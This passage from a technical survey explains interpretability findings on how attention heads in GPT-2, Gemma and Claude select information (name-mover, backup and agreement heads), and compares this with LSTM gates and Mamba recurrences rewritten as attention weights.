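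2. run the original sentence again with every head held at its original output, except head 7.9, which gets its output from the three-name version, and record the queries that the name-mover heads form;
3. run the original sentence a last time with only those queries replaced, and measure the lead of "Mary" over "John".

Because the second step holds the other heads fixed, the change can reach the queries only directly or through feed-forward layers. Patching each of four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) clearly reduced the average lead across more than 200 pairs of sentences. When Wang and colleagues patched all four at once, the name-mover heads gave more weight to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

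They did not run the same test on the name-mover heads' keys because they reasoned that the key at "Mary" comes too early to contain much about the task. That argument also applies to the first "John" but not to the second, whose key could contain information that the name is a repeat.

The inhibition heads could be sending the repeated name itself or its position. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which they had changed the name, swapped the positions of the two names, or done both. The table gives the correct name's average lead over the wrong one, which is negative when the model preferred the wrong name.

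| Name signal | Original position signal | Swapped position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| From the other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Swapping the position signal is enough to make the model prefer the wrong name, while swapping the name signal only halves the lead. Wang and colleagues fit all six results with

$$\text{lead} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,N$$

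where $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the swapped one, and $N$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or swapped name. The average error is 7% of the original lead. This experiment replaced the heads' whole outputs and not only their path into the queries, so the numbers may include effects by other routes.

The output of the inhibition heads depends on the position of the first "John", though they don't attend to it. They read this position from the second "John", where the duplicate-token and induction heads have written it. Patching the outputs of those earlier heads with a different position signal had at least 88% of the effect of patching the inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8% of that effect. The position seems to be relative, since putting more text before the sentence left the lead practically unchanged (3.57, compared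 with 3.56). The signal thus directs the name-mover heads away from the first "John".

Wang and colleagues do not say how a query encodes this pointer. Each head's query in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers, and path patching replaces all of them together, so the experiments did not show what any single query dimension encodes.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name-mover heads at once, the lead fell by only 5%. They knocked out each head by replacing its output with the head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name to choose but keeps what all such sentences share.

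Path patching on the damaged model showed that this was because other late heads, which had contributed little before, now raised the score of "Mary". One of the negative heads, 10.7, also switched from lowering the score to raising it. Wang and colleagues labelled the eight strongest of the newly contributing heads backup name-mover heads, leaving out heads that already had another role and using a cut-off that they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name-mover heads. Of the other four, two attend equally to "Mary" and to the first "John" and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of "John".

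"Interpretability in the Wild" suggests that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, taught the model to tolerate missing heads, but it does not test this. A researcher who ablated the name-mover heads without checking whether other heads compensated would have concluded that the name-mover heads hardly mattered.

### How complete is the circuit?

With every head outside the circuit knocked out, the remaining 26 kept 87% of the original lead. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, so a close match does not show that a circuit is complete.

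Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should stay similar. They did when the removed heads were a random set or all of one kind, but a search for the worst cases found sets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original lead. The full model evidently has other ways to do the task that the circuit leaves out.

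According to this account, the model rejects names that occur twice, so repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives her something. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

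The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward layers. Wang and colleagues found that removing any single feed-forward layer except the first did little damage, but the model could not do the task when they removed all the layers after the first.

### Agreement neurons in GPT-2

In the English LSTM, two units stored the subject's grammatical number in their cells until the verb. A Transformer has no cells that carry information from word to word, so attention has to bring the number from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb.

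Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 that do this, using sentence templates from the LSTM study and adding relative clauses. By "neuron" they mean one of the numbers in a layer's output vector, of which GPT-2 small has 768 per layer. For each neuron, they changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, recorded the neuron's new value, and then ran the original sentence with only that neuron set to the new value. They measured the relative change in

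$$y = \frac{p(\text{wrong verb form})}{p(\text{correct verb form})}$$

If a neuron's new value raises $y$ from 0.05 to 0.10, for instance, its effect is 1.

The effects followed two patterns. When the verb directly followed its subject, as in "the athlete confuses", the effects of the strongest neurons kept growing in higher layers. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero in the last. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of them only for adjacent words, and compare them with the short-range and long-range units in LSTMs. Transformer-XL, another left-to-right language model, showed the same two patterns. XLNet, which learns to predict words in many different orders, showed only the second pattern.

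The two patterns may have a simpler explanation, which Finlayson and colleagues do not discuss, if the neurons they changed were those at the subject's position. When the verb comes next, the model predicts it from that position, so neurons there can affect the verb up to the last layer. When another word separates the subject and verb, attention heads have to copy the number to a later position, and changing the subject's neurons after that has no effect. The drop to 0 fits this well, because neurons in the last layer feed directly into the prediction at their own position. The same heads and neurons could then be involved in both cases.

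They tried to test attention heads in the same way but got no consistent results. They also found that GPT-2 always predicts the verb with higher confidence when the subject is plural than when it is singular. They suggest that the plural may be the default and cite Jumelet and colleagues as finding the same in LSTMs, but that study found a singular default.

### The head that carries the subject's number in Gemma

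Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, did find such a head in Gemma 2B, an open language model from Google. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "executive" and "executives". In each sentence, a relative clause beginning with "that" separates the subject from the verb, which is a form of "has" or "is". They ran the model on one sentence of a pair, replaced a single activation with the corresponding one from the other sentence, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other verb form.

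In early layers, only the activations at the subject mattered much. In middle layers, some information about the subject's number also reached "that" and the verb after it. In layer 13, attention moved this information to the last position, where the model predicts the main verb. Most of this effect came from one head, L13H7 (layer 13, head 7). L17H4 had a smaller effect in the same direction, while L17H7 worked against the correct verb form, much like the negative name-mover heads in GPT-2.

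A feed-forward layer follows the attention heads in each layer, and the one in layer 13 contributes most to the choice of verb. Almost all of that contribution comes from a single neuron, number 2069. Here a neuron is a unit inside the feed-forward layer, unlike the neurons of Finlayson and colleagues. Its value is a product

$$n = g(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x}) \times (\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

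where $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream and $g$ is a function that stays near 0 for clearly negative inputs and roughly equals its input for large positive ones. When $n$ is positive, the neuron raises the scores of forms such as "are" and "were". When it is negative, it raises "is", "has" and "was".

Ferrando and Costa-jussà multiplied the output of L13H7 by the neuron's input weights, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$, and got negative values for singular subjects and positive ones for plural subjects. The head's contribution to the neuron's input therefore has the right sign in both cases. The main direction in which the head's output varies also separates singular from plural subjects.

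The formula contains a gate that, unlike an LSTM gate, can exceed 1. In the last layer, this gate responds to grammatical number. When the subject is singular, the output of L13H7 pushes the input to neuron 1138's gate below 0, so the neuron stays off. With plural subjects, the gate opens and the neuron promotes plural verbs in languages other than English, such as "ont" in French and "abbiano" in Italian.

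The same heads were also important in Spanish. To test whether the two languages share the number signal, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction they had found in English and added it to the output of L13H7 on Spanish sentences. This changed the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction changed it from plural to singular. In one example, "era" and "fue" ("was") dropped out of the ten most likely words while "son" ("are") and "eran" ("were") entered, and most of the others stayed.

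This is good evidence that the direction controls the verb's number. It doesn't show that the model depends on L13H7 alone, because the model could also have backup heads like those in GPT-2. Two related models had a similar head, L19H3 in Gemma 2 2B and L22H6 in Gemma 7B. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the Spanish prediction for plural subjects but only weakened it for singular ones.

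The study covers queries in much less detail. L13H7 attends broadly to the sentence, whereas L17H4 focuses on the subject. The broad attention makes sense if the subject's number has already spread to other words by that layer, since the head can collect it from several places. A search for heads that attend from verbs to subjects, like the one Clark and colleagues ran on BERT, could therefore miss L13H7, the most important head. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not patch the queries of L13H7, so nobody knows which earlier components, if any, direct it. They also did not assign a meaning to any single query dimension.

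### Agreement circuits since 2024

Ferrando and Costa-jussà note, among other limits, that they tested only Gemma models and two languages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for agreement circuits in five models, using different sets of nouns. Its 75 circuits kept an average of 89.5 to 93.8% of the full model's accuracy, depending on the model, and the worst kept 80.9%.

The paper grouped the nouns by how common they are, and circuits from different groups contained partly different connections. But circuits from different random samples of equally common nouns differed about as much. The list of connections therefore depends partly on the sample, and a connection may appear in one list but not another even though the model works the same way.

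*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) extends the tracing to 29 languages, 24 of which clearly mark agreement on the verb. It keeps only examples where the model produces the right verb form, so it cannot explain errors. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), earlier causal studies mostly compared constructions word by word and had hardly examined whether different constructions share attention heads.

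### Explaining attention scores by pairs of features

Path patching shows which earlier heads change a query, but researchers must work out separately what those heads write. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct method, applied to Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers label it by the text that activates it, for example "name of an aunt or uncle". Putting these sums into the formula for an attention score gives

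$$\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j = \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n \,(W_Q \mathbf{f}_m) \cdot (W_K \mathbf{f}_n) + \text{remaining terms}$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_m$ and $\mathbf{f}_n$ are features, $a_m$ is how active feature $m$ is at the query's position, and $b_n$ is how active feature $n$ is at the key's position. The remaining terms cover a constant part and whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one query-side feature paired with one key-side feature, so the researchers can rank the pairs by contribution to see which ones make the score high.

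One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts ends "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model adds "Sally". The heads involved seem to combine two criteria, attending to any name and especially to names of aunts and uncles. These criteria are broader than that of a textbook induction head, which would attend from the second "Aunt" to the token after the first one. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict common names for aunts.

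In a second prompt, the aunt is "Mary Sue" and the text ends at "Aunt Mary". A query-side feature for "Mary" matches a key-side feature for "the token after Mary", as in a standard induction head. Aunt-or-uncle features on the two sides also match, which independently adds to the attention score. A query can therefore contain several search criteria.

Two experiments changed queries directly. In one, Kamath and colleagues studied a model that answers "grand" ("big") when asked in French for the opposite of "petit" ("small"). When they weakened features for "opposite" in the queries of the heads involved, the model began to suggest synonyms of "petit", such as "faible" ("weak").

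In the second experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, while discordance heads do so when the two clash. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one on the query side, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums. They distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently by recognising numbers that are 5 apart, and there is no clear sign that the model works out the answer first.

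To change the model's behaviour in the "Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention patterns, which suggests that later heads otherwise compensate for the intervention, as the backup heads did in GPT-2.

The method explains attention scores but not the final weights, which also depend on the scores at all other positions. In the invented example with "Mary" and "John", the feature pairs behind the score for "Mary" would be the same before and after the inhibition. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs at every position, including those that lower a score, but they have no automatic way to pick out the inhibition that matters. They also leave out the effect of word position, and they label a head only by its role on the prompt studied. The examples are case studies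 on a model whose weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat them on that model.

Because a feature is a direction that mixes many entries of the residual stream, and $W_Q$ mixes them again, the method gives meanings to parts of a query but not to any single query dimension. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an induction head that matches line endings by sound. In a head that copies words, the strongest pair of features would be "the current token is X" and "the token after X". In the sound-matching head, features for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line help to explain why it attends from "gleam" back to the line that ended in "dream".

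Other methods find the meaningful parts without an autoencoder. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that earlier components write and that a later head's attention depends on. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits a head's queries and keys into subspaces of a few directions each. One subspace can represent the category of a word, and another which items in a text belong together. An attention score is high when a query and a key align within such a subspace. The method also measures how much of a score the known subspaces leave unexplained, which helps reveal when an explanation is incomplete.

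### Unusually large values in queries and keys

In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that a few dimensions of the queries and keys were much larger than the rest in models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They called a dimension massive if its size over a whole text was more than five times the average for that head. The massive dimensions fell at nearly the same positions in different heads. The values that heads copy had no such pattern.

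Jin and colleagues attribute this to rotary position encoding, which many recent models use to represent word order. It groups the entries of a query or key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the word's position $m$:

$$\text{angle} = m\,\theta_j, \qquad \theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d}$$

where $j$ is the number of the pair and $d$ the number of entries. With 128 entries, the first pair completes a full turn in about six words, while the last turns by less than 7 degrees over 1,000 words. The slow pairs say little about position, which leaves them free to carry something else, and these are the pairs with the massive values. The pattern appeared in all nine families of models with rotary encoding that the researchers list and in none of the four without it, including GPT-2.

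To find out what the massive values do, researchers replaced the largest entry in each query and key with the average while the model read the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the replacement.

| Task | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Finding a code hidden in a short text | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
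| Judging film reviews (IMDB) | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Facts about cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |

Replacing the smallest entries instead changed almost nothing. Jin and colleagues conclude that the massive values matter for using information in the prompt and much less for recalling facts learned in training. Another of their experiments fits this conclusion. When the prompt falsely stated that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, intact models did no better than chance when asked whether it is in the United States. Models without the massive values did better, apparently because they ignored the false statement.

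The contrast is probably less sharp than the table suggests. Guessing whether film reviews are positive or negative would be right about half the time, so a model that scores 1.8% is no longer giving usable answers. The disrupted Llama model also produced highly repetitive text on these reviews. The change seems to damage the model's output in general, and this damage may have less effect on questions that need only a short factual answer. If the questions about cities have two possible answers, the models still lost between about a quarter and a half of their advantage over guessing on them. The comparison with the smallest entries is also weak, because replacing them may not alter a query as much as replacing the largest entry does.

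Jin and colleagues come closest to a finding about particular query dimensions, because rotary encoding rotates each pair of entries at a fixed speed. But they replaced the largest entries in every head and layer at once, and they propose only that the group as a whole serves to use information from the prompt. They did not change a single dimension of one head and show that it stands for a particular word, name or grammatical number.

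## LSTM gates rewritten as attention weights

An attention head gives each earlier position a weight and adds up the weighted values. An LSTM unit doesn't compute these weights, but its cell also holds a mixture of material from earlier words, in proportions that the gates determine. Levy and colleagues derived these proportions and tested how much of an LSTM's performance depends on them.

### Unrolling the cell

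The derivation needs only the cell equation, $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t \tilde{c}_t$. The old value $c_{t-1}$ came from the same equation one step earlier, so we can substitute that step, then the one before it, and so on:

$$c_t = i_t\tilde{c}_t + f_t\,i_{t-1}\tilde{c}_{t-1} + f_t f_{t-1}\,i_{t-2}\tilde{c}_{t-2} + \dots$$

In compact form, this is

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_{t,j}\,\tilde{c}_j, \qquad w_{t,j} = i_j \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k$$

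The weight on an earlier candidate value is the input gate at the word where it was computed, multiplied by the forget gates at every word after it, up to the current one. A nonzero initial cell state adds one more term, which is that state multiplied by all the forget gates so far.

The table applies the formula to the worked example "the boys near the car", at the word "car".

| Source | Weight at "car" | Value | Contribution to the cell |
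|---|---|---|---|
| Left over from earlier text | 0.05 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| boys | 0.9 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.77 | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| near | 0.3 × 0.95² ≈ 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0.05 | −0.8 | −0.04 |

The contributions add up to 0.59, the same cell value as in the step-by-step calculation. The attention head in the same example, also with invented numbers, gave "boys" a weight of 0.78 and "car" a weight of 0.11.

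These weights apply to candidate values, which depend on the previous hidden activations as well as the current word. In a real LSTM, the candidate at "near" could therefore already encode that the subject is plural, and a large weight on "near" might reflect information from "boys". Attention patterns have the same problem, because in Gemma, information about the subject's number had partly spread to later words before the main head collected it.

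### How much of an LSTM is the weighted sum?

Levy and colleagues describe an LSTM as a combination of two recurrent models, a plain recurrence that computes each candidate value from the previous hidden activations and a weighted sum in the cell. They suspected that the weighted sum accounted for most of the LSTM's performance, so they trained versions with parts removed.

The mildest change made the candidate value a linear function of the current input alone. A second version also dropped the output gate. A third kept the simplified candidate value and also computed the gates from the current input alone, so only the cell carried information from one step to the next. The last version removed the gates and the cell, leaving a plain recurrent network.

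They tested these on predicting the next word in newspaper text, answering questions about a passage, parsing sentences and translating English into German. The table gives results for the larger of two language models and one of two question-answering systems. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for the other measures.

| Version | Next word (perplexity) | Question answering (F1) | Parsing (labelled accuracy) | Translation (BLEU) |
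|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 78.8 | 77.5 | 88.05 | 38.19 |
| Candidate from current input | 76.0 | 78.2 | 88.49 | 37.84 |
| The same, without output gate | 78.5 | 77.2 | 88.31 | 38.36 |
| Candidate and gates from current input | 82.9 | 76.6 | 87.96 | 36.98 |
| No gates and no cell | 126.1 | 73.3 | 84.61 | 26.52 |

Removing the recurrence from the candidate values did little harm to performance and improved next-word prediction. Removing the gates and the cell severely reduced performance, especially on next-word prediction and translation. The comparison favours the full LSTM, because Levy and colleagues used training settings that earlier researchers had tuned for it. Their only change was to lower the learning rate for the gateless translation model, whose training otherwise broke down.

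This is good evidence that the weighted sum can account for most of an LSTM's performance on these tasks. It doesn't show how much the gates and the cell each contribute, since the last version lacks both. Levy and colleagues report five-run averages only for the full LSTM, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

The third version, whose gates see only the current input, is the most interesting for agreement. In a single layer of this kind, the input gate at "cars" has the same value whether "cars" is the subject or an attractor. The singular and plural units of the English LSTM treat those two cases differently, and their gates receive strong signals from a unit that tracks the sentence's structure. Gates that see only the current input could not do this unless a lower layer passed them inputs that already contain context. The third version's modest losses do not show that gates can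 do without context, because Levy and colleagues did not test agreement, and sentences with attractors are a small part of ordinary text.

Levy and colleagues also plotted the weights of the simplified model that has no output gate. In the language model, common function words lost their weight quickly, while rare words that signalled the topic kept theirs over very long distances. In the parser, by contrast, function words that help to determine the syntax tended to keep their weight, and the weights on head words often lasted to the end of the phrase. Each square combines the weights of all the units into one number, so the plots cannot show which units kept information about a word.

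### Removing one kind of gate

The formula also shows what the network loses when one kind of gate stays fixed at 1. Without forget gates, a candidate value keeps its original weight permanently. In the worked example, the cell would hold 0.2 + 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.88 at "car", and a later singular subject would have to add a negative value to cancel it. Without input gates, every candidate value enters at full weight. The singular candidate at "car" would then outweigh the plural one from "boys", and the cell would end at about −0.11. A network trained without a gate can partly avoid these problems by learning different weights, so experiments are needed to measure how much removing the gate matters.

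Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, trained LSTMs on several tasks with one kind of gate removed at a time. In the arithmetic task, the network read an addition or subtraction with random letters scattered among the digits, then wrote the answer digit by digit. In the XML task, it predicted the next character in a sequence of nested tags, where each closing tag has to repeat the name of the tag it closes. The language models in the table had 20 million weights and used dropout. The last row comes from Wu and King's speech synthesis network.

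| Task and measure | Full LSTM | No forget gate | No input gate | No output gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, accuracy (%) | 89.2 | 29.3 | 75.1 | 86.7 |
| XML, accuracy (%) | 42.5 | 23.4 | 41.4 | 42.1 |
| Next word, perplexity (lower is better) | 81.4 | 100.8 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Nottingham music, prediction error (lower is better) | 3.40 | 3.42 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Speech synthesis, distortion in dB (lower is better) | 4.14 | 4.68 | 4.18 | 4.14 |

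The forget gate mattered most on every task except music. Jozefowicz and colleagues write that it was relatively unimportant for language modelling, but their figures for the larger models contradict this. The LSTM without a forget gate had a perplexity of 100.8, worse than the 97.7 of a plain recurrent network with no gates. Their claim does fit the smaller models without dropout, which predicted the next word correctly 8.9% of the time with the forget gate and 8.8% without it. The plain network also scored 8.8%, so that measure hardly distinguishes the designs.

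The input-gate column is less certain. In Jozefowicz and colleagues' printed equations, $i$ is a tanh and the factor it multiplies is a sigmoid, which would make the sigmoid factor the gate. The output gate is also printed as a tanh, so it could be negative.

In Wu and King's study, 30 listeners compared pairs of synthesised sentences. They preferred the full LSTM to the version without a forget gate in 74.3% of comparisons, and preferred the version without it in 20.3%. Removing the input gate or the output gate did not significantly affect their preferences.

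Greff and colleagues found that the input and output gates matter more on some other tasks. Because each design may need its own training settings, they tried 200 random combinations of settings for every design and task and compared the best 20. Removing the forget gate significantly hurt performance on speech recognition, handwriting recognition and music, where the task was to predict the notes of Bach chorales. Removing the input or output gate hurt speech and handwriting recognition but made no significant difference on music. They guessed that language modelling would behave like music. The results of Jozefowicz and colleagues roughly agree, since removing either gate raised perplexity by less than four points.

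The forget gate is important probably because no other part of the unit can lower the weight of something already in the cell. Without an input gate, a candidate value near 0 still adds almost nothing to the cell, and without an output gate, the layers that read a hidden activation can learn to give it a small weight.

### An LSTM with only a forget gate

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, removed the LSTM's input and output gates. In their network, JANET, the forget gate $f$ sets the weight of the input to $1-f$. They also dropped the tanh that an LSTM applies to the cell before output, so the hidden activation is the cell itself.

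JANET, which has about half as many weights as the LSTM, did better on three classification tasks, each averaged over ten runs. It scored 99.0% against the LSTM's 98.5% on handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, 92.5% against 91.0% on the same digits with the pixels scrambled, and 89.4% against 87.4% on recordings of single heartbeats. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby expect the LSTM to do better at predicting the next word, where the network has to produce an output at every step, but they didn't test this. A classifier that gives one answer at the end has less need to hide a stored value before then.

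JANET's success seems to conflict with Greff and colleagues' finding that the output tanh is critical. Their suggested explanation is that linking the input and forget gates keeps the cell from growing without limit. When the input weight is $1-f$, the weights in the sum, including the weight on the starting value, add up to 1, so the cell is a weighted average of numbers between −1 and 1. They saw no significant drop in performance on any task when they linked the gates this way.

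JANET worked best when it added slightly more to the cell than the forget gate removed. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby subtracted 1 from the gate's weighted sum when they computed the input weight, so a forget gate of 0.95 lets in about 0.13 of the candidate value instead of 0.05. The weights on the previous cell value and the candidate then add up to more than 1, but the cell value still can't exceed about 2.7 in size.

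Their results also depended on the forget gates' starting values. If the gates begin training at about 0.73, a common choice, a value loses more than 95% of its weight in ten steps. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby therefore spread the starting values so that the units that forget most slowly began at about 0.9987 on the digit task. A value in those units keeps 97% of its weight after 20 steps. Jozefowicz and colleagues found that even starting at 0.73 was much better than starting at 0.5, which results from small random weights. Starting at 0.73 lowered the perplexity of their large language model from 81.4 to 79.8.

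### Where the likeness ends

Levy and colleagues call the cell's computation a "cousin" of self-attention but list several differences. An LSTM has a separate set of weights for every unit, whereas an attention head gives each position one weight and applies it to every number copied from that position. The singular and plural units of the English LSTM could therefore give the same noun very different weights. A Transformer layer with eight heads is in between, with eight weights for each pair of positions.

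The weights in an LSTM also don't have to add up to 1. In the worked example they add up to about 1.18, including the leftover value, and the sum can grow as large as the number of words. In an LSTM with separate gates, letting in a new word therefore doesn't by itself reduce the weight on an old one, whereas under a softmax it does.

An LSTM's weight on an earlier word can only stay the same or fall, because each new step multiplies it by a forget gate that is at most 1. If the forget gate at "near" had been 0.05, the weight on "boys" at "car" would have been about 0.04, and no later gate could have raised it. Another unit might still hold the information, and the network could write it back from there, but the original unit can't recover it on its own.

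There is a further limit that matters more for the comparison with queries. Take two earlier words $j$ and $m$, with $j$ before $m$. The ratio of their weights in one LSTM unit is

$$\frac{w_{t,j}}{w_{t,m}} = \frac{i_j}{i_m}\prod_{k=j+1}^{m} f_k$$

The current position $t$ does not appear on the right. For "boys" and "near" the ratio is 0.9 × 0.95 / 0.3 = 2.85, and it stays at 2.85 at every later word, whatever that word is. Later forget gates shrink both weights by the same factor. In an attention head, the corresponding ratio is

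$$\frac{A_{t,j}}{A_{t,m}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_t \cdot (\mathbf{k}_j - \mathbf{k}_m)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

which contains the query at the current position. A head can therefore favour "boy" at one position and "cars" at another, using the same two keys.

The output gate does depend on the current position, but it multiplies the whole contents of the cell after the tanh. It can hide or release the mixture, but it cannot extract "boys" from a cell that also contains "car". An LSTM layer can select one of the two words only if they are already in different units, so that it can open one unit's output gate and close the other's. It therefore has to separate the words when it reads them, before later context determines which one is needed.

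### Carrying a number forward or fetching it at the verb

The practical difference appears in subject-verb agreement, where the number units in the English LSTM carry the subject's grammatical number through every word up to the verb, while a head in Gemma retrieves it at the position where the model predicts the verb.

An LSTM that carries the subject's number forward can lose some of it at every step. If the forget gate is 0.95 at each word, 36% of the original value remains after 20 words. An attention head has no such decay, but it can lose the number because every additional word competes for its weight. Suppose the subject has a score of 3 and every other word a score of 0. The subject then gets a weight of 0.83 in a five-word text and 0.29 in a 50-word text. The loss depends on how many words compete and how well they match the query. Distance to the subject matters only if the scores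 depend on position.

A number unit can't store the second subject in a nested sentence, where both subjects come before either verb. A Transformer still has the keys and values of both subjects when it reaches each verb, so it doesn't have to discard one. GPT-2 also failed on such sentences, so having both subjects available evidently isn't enough if the query selects the wrong one.

A Transformer keeps all earlier positions available and compares each new position with every one of them, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. An LSTM does a fixed amount of work per word, and its memory stays the same size. This is why researchers have gone back to gated recurrent models for long texts.

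### Attention weights inside Mamba

One of these models is Mamba, from 2023, a language model design that replaces attention with a recurrence whose settings change with the input. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled it much as Levy and colleagues had unrolled the LSTM. Each channel of a Mamba layer, roughly one coordinate of its input, has a small state of $N$ numbers. At step $t$, number $m$ of the state follows

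$$s_t[m] = a_t[m]\,s_{t-1}[m] + b_t[m]\,x_t, \qquad y_t = \sum_{m=1}^{N} r_t[m]\,s_t[m]$$

where $y_t$ is the channel's output. Substituting backwards gives the weight that the output at $t$ puts on the input at $j$:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \sum_{m=1}^{N} r_t[m]\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} a_k[m]\right) b_j[m]$$

The factor $a$ works like a forget gate, $b$ like an input gate and $r$ like an output gate, except that $b$ and $r$ can be negative or larger than 1. Mamba also links forgetting to writing through a single positive number $\Delta_t$, computed from the current input. The forget factor is $e^{\Delta_t A}$, where $A$ is a learned constant, and $b$ is $\Delta_t$ times another function of the input. If $A$ is −1, a $\Delta_t$ of 3 gives a forget factor of 0.05 and a strong write, while a $\Delta_t$ of 0.05 gives a forget factor of 0.95 and a weak write. These forget factors match the two forget-gate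 settings in the worked example.

Ali and colleagues describe $r_t$ as a query and $b_j$ as a key. The comparison fits better here than it would for one LSTM unit, because the sum runs over $N$ numbers. If $s[1]$ stores the first word and $s[2]$ the second, a later word can read either one by changing $r_t$. But within a single state number, as in an LSTM cell, later words cannot change the balance between two earlier words. Later words can therefore pick out at most $N$ items independently from a channel, whereas an attention head keeps a separate key and value for every word.

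The paper also states a theorem that one channel can express every function a single Transformer head can, and that the reverse does not hold for a whole layer. Matching a head on long texts seems to need a state that grows with the text. The theorem concerns what a channel could compute in principle, and trained models may do something quite different.

Mamba has far more of these weight tables than a Transformer. A small Mamba image model has 384 channels per layer, each with $N$ tables, while a comparable Transformer has three heads per layer, each with one. To plot the tables, Ali and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled them, so the plots don't show whether a word raises or lowers an output. The plots looked similar to Transformer attention patterns, with links between distant words mostly in the deeper layers.

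Ali and colleagues tested the weights on image classifiers by blacking out parts of a picture, starting with those the weights marked as most relevant. Average accuracy was 17.3% for the Mamba model and 20.7% for the Transformer, and a lower figure means the weights were better at finding the parts that mattered. When they started with the least relevant parts, where a higher figure is better, the Transformer averaged 40.8% and the Mamba model 34.0%. They suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, and they warn against using such scores to rank the models. The tests show that the weights carry some information about which inputs matter, but not what any particular gate-like factor encodes.

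### Other gated recurrent models

Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extended the method to more of Mamba's layer and to other models. Mamba also blends each word with a few of its neighbours before the recurrence and multiplies the result by a further gate afterwards. Wolf and colleagues write the whole layer as one table of weights multiplied by the input:

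$$H = W \,\hat{\alpha}\, Z\, M$$

Here $M$ does the blending, $Z$ rescales each source position, $\hat{\alpha}$ is the table from the recurrence, and $W$ is the final gate, which rescales each destination position. They report that explanations based on $H$ beat those based on $\hat{\alpha}$ alone.

So one model has at least two attention tables, depending on which parts the researcher counts as weights and which as content. The same choice arises for an LSTM, where the weights can include or omit the output gate. The tables also change with the input. Replacing "boys" with "boy" alters the candidate value and may alter the gates, so the table for one sentence doesn't predict the effect of changing a word in it.

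Griffin, another recent design, has a recurrent layer with the update

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-a_t^2}\; i_t x_t$$

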